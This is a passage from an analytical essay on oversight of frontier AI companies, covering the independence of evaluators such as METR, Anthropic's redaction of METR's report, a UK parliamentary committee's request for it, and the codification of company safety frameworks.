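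According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it for money or operations. Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture sells its clients services built on Anthropic's models under a partnership announced in 2025, so it less clearly meets that rule.

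At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require evaluators inside companies. The law's other four elements were risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how far AI may improve itself without people, and control of the overall pace. Amodei believes that a responsible practice at one company spreads to others, partly because job candidates tell the companies they turn down why they preferred Anthropic. Amodei's evidence is mostly personal experience of recruiting. Several companies did promise to work with outside evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but they signed it in September, the same month as Amodei's first essay, and the promise may have had other causes.

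The fullest criticism came before METR published its November findings. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It has about 35 staff, while Anthropic employs thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges also traced part of METR's funding through RAND to a foundation whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, though he conceded he could not prove the donors had intended this.

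Gyges's last objection matters most for comparison with older offices. Bank supervisors, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at power plants, work for the government, and the companies they oversee cannot remove them. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Bank supervision is also largely secret, so Anthropic's redactions are less unusual than they look. But a public authority receives a bank's confidential information and can act on it, whereas in November the withheld evidence stayed with Anthropic and a nonprofit that had no power to act on it.

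METR's conduct resolves only part of this. It said publicly in May that Anthropic's reasoning was inadequate, and in November that the company's July models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do either. But candour does not give METR power, and Gyges's concern about revocable access would remain even if no METR employee had ties to Anthropic.

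Others have made the charge of regulatory capture in a different sense, that a leading company wants rules that suit it and burden its rivals. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the phrase about Amodei's November plan. Karpf (2026) had made a related point in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreeing that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubting that the industry should police itself, least of all on the advice of the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation.

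A law that stopped companies from expelling evaluators could meet Gyges's objection, but it would meet Karpf's only if someone other than the companies chose the evaluators. The most important details are therefore who picks and pays the evaluators and which public body may see their findings. An evaluator whom a company selects and pays would be in much the same position as the assessor who relied on Google's own statements about its privacy programme.

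### No legislature, but investors

The dispute over the redactions soon showed how a company's oversight differs from an agency's. In September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) announced a hearing on AI security in the British House of Commons and listed suggested questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent testing. On 27 November Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked Anthropic for METR's full report.

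The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share commercially sensitive material that might accelerate other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, arguing that reasons for not publishing the material did not justify refusing to share it in confidence with a parliamentary committee. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

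Unlike an inspector general, METR has no right to have its findings passed to a legislature unedited. Byrne's request was not binding, so Anthropic could decline it. The US Congress could compel the company to produce the report, and Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it do so.

Anthropic's reason for secrecy is also harder to test than an agency's would be. Disclosing information that speeds up competitors could make AI more dangerous, and the company could also lose its lead. Safety and commercial interest would justify the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which of them decided a particular case. Confidential disclosure to Byrne's committee would address most of the safety concern, which is why his second letter was harder to refuse than his first.

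Companies that sell shares face legal liability for misleading statements in their filings, whereas a misleading risk report may bring little more than criticism. This may help explain why Anthropic's declaration that it had met its threshold appeared in a securities filing. But securities law is concerned with what buyers of shares need to know, and a danger that falls mainly on the public can matter less to shareholders than a slower release. Anthropic's structure limits shareholders' pressure by giving them almost no control, but it also leaves the founders and the Trust as the only people inside the company who can insist on caution.

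### Support, law and profession

OpenAI's head of preparedness most resembles the older posts that depended on one executive, such as Peter Swire's at the White House budget office, which lapsed with a change of administration. However, OpenAI replaced its head of preparedness without a change of chief executive. The team outlasted each departure, but none of its early leaders stayed long enough to establish practices that would bind their successors. Kaplan has had longer to do so at Anthropic, and as a founder he depends less on the chief executive's goodwill.

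Legal protection for these posts is rare, and neither Anthropic's officer nor OpenAI's head of preparedness has anything like that given to German data protection officers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest, because two attorneys general can hold the company to agreed terms that protect the committee's existence and powers. Those terms cannot make members use their powers, and confidentiality prevents the public from finding out whether they have.

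The frameworks look more like a lasting precedent than the posts do. According to GovAI, company safety frameworks provided a foundation for California's and New York's laws on advanced AI and for the EU AI Act. New York's law requires what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had started doing voluntarily. Anthropic published its first policy before the others, but the British government was asking companies for such documents in the autumn of 2023, ahead of its AI summit. Codification has made writing a framework mandatory but left companies free to change its contents, as all three companies had already done.

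AI safety evaluators are becoming a profession, and they move easily between employers. Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI, and Christiano from Anthropic's Trust to a government institute. Evaluators who move can bring good methods with them, as DoubleClick's privacy staff did. They do not yet have an association like the privacy officers', with its own examination and shared standards, so each company still largely decides who counts as a qualified evaluator. The field is also small, and evaluators often know the people they evaluate. Lauren Edelman's warning about symbolic compliance applies here, because evaluators who learn their trade mainly inside the companies may come to share the companies' view of what is safe enough.
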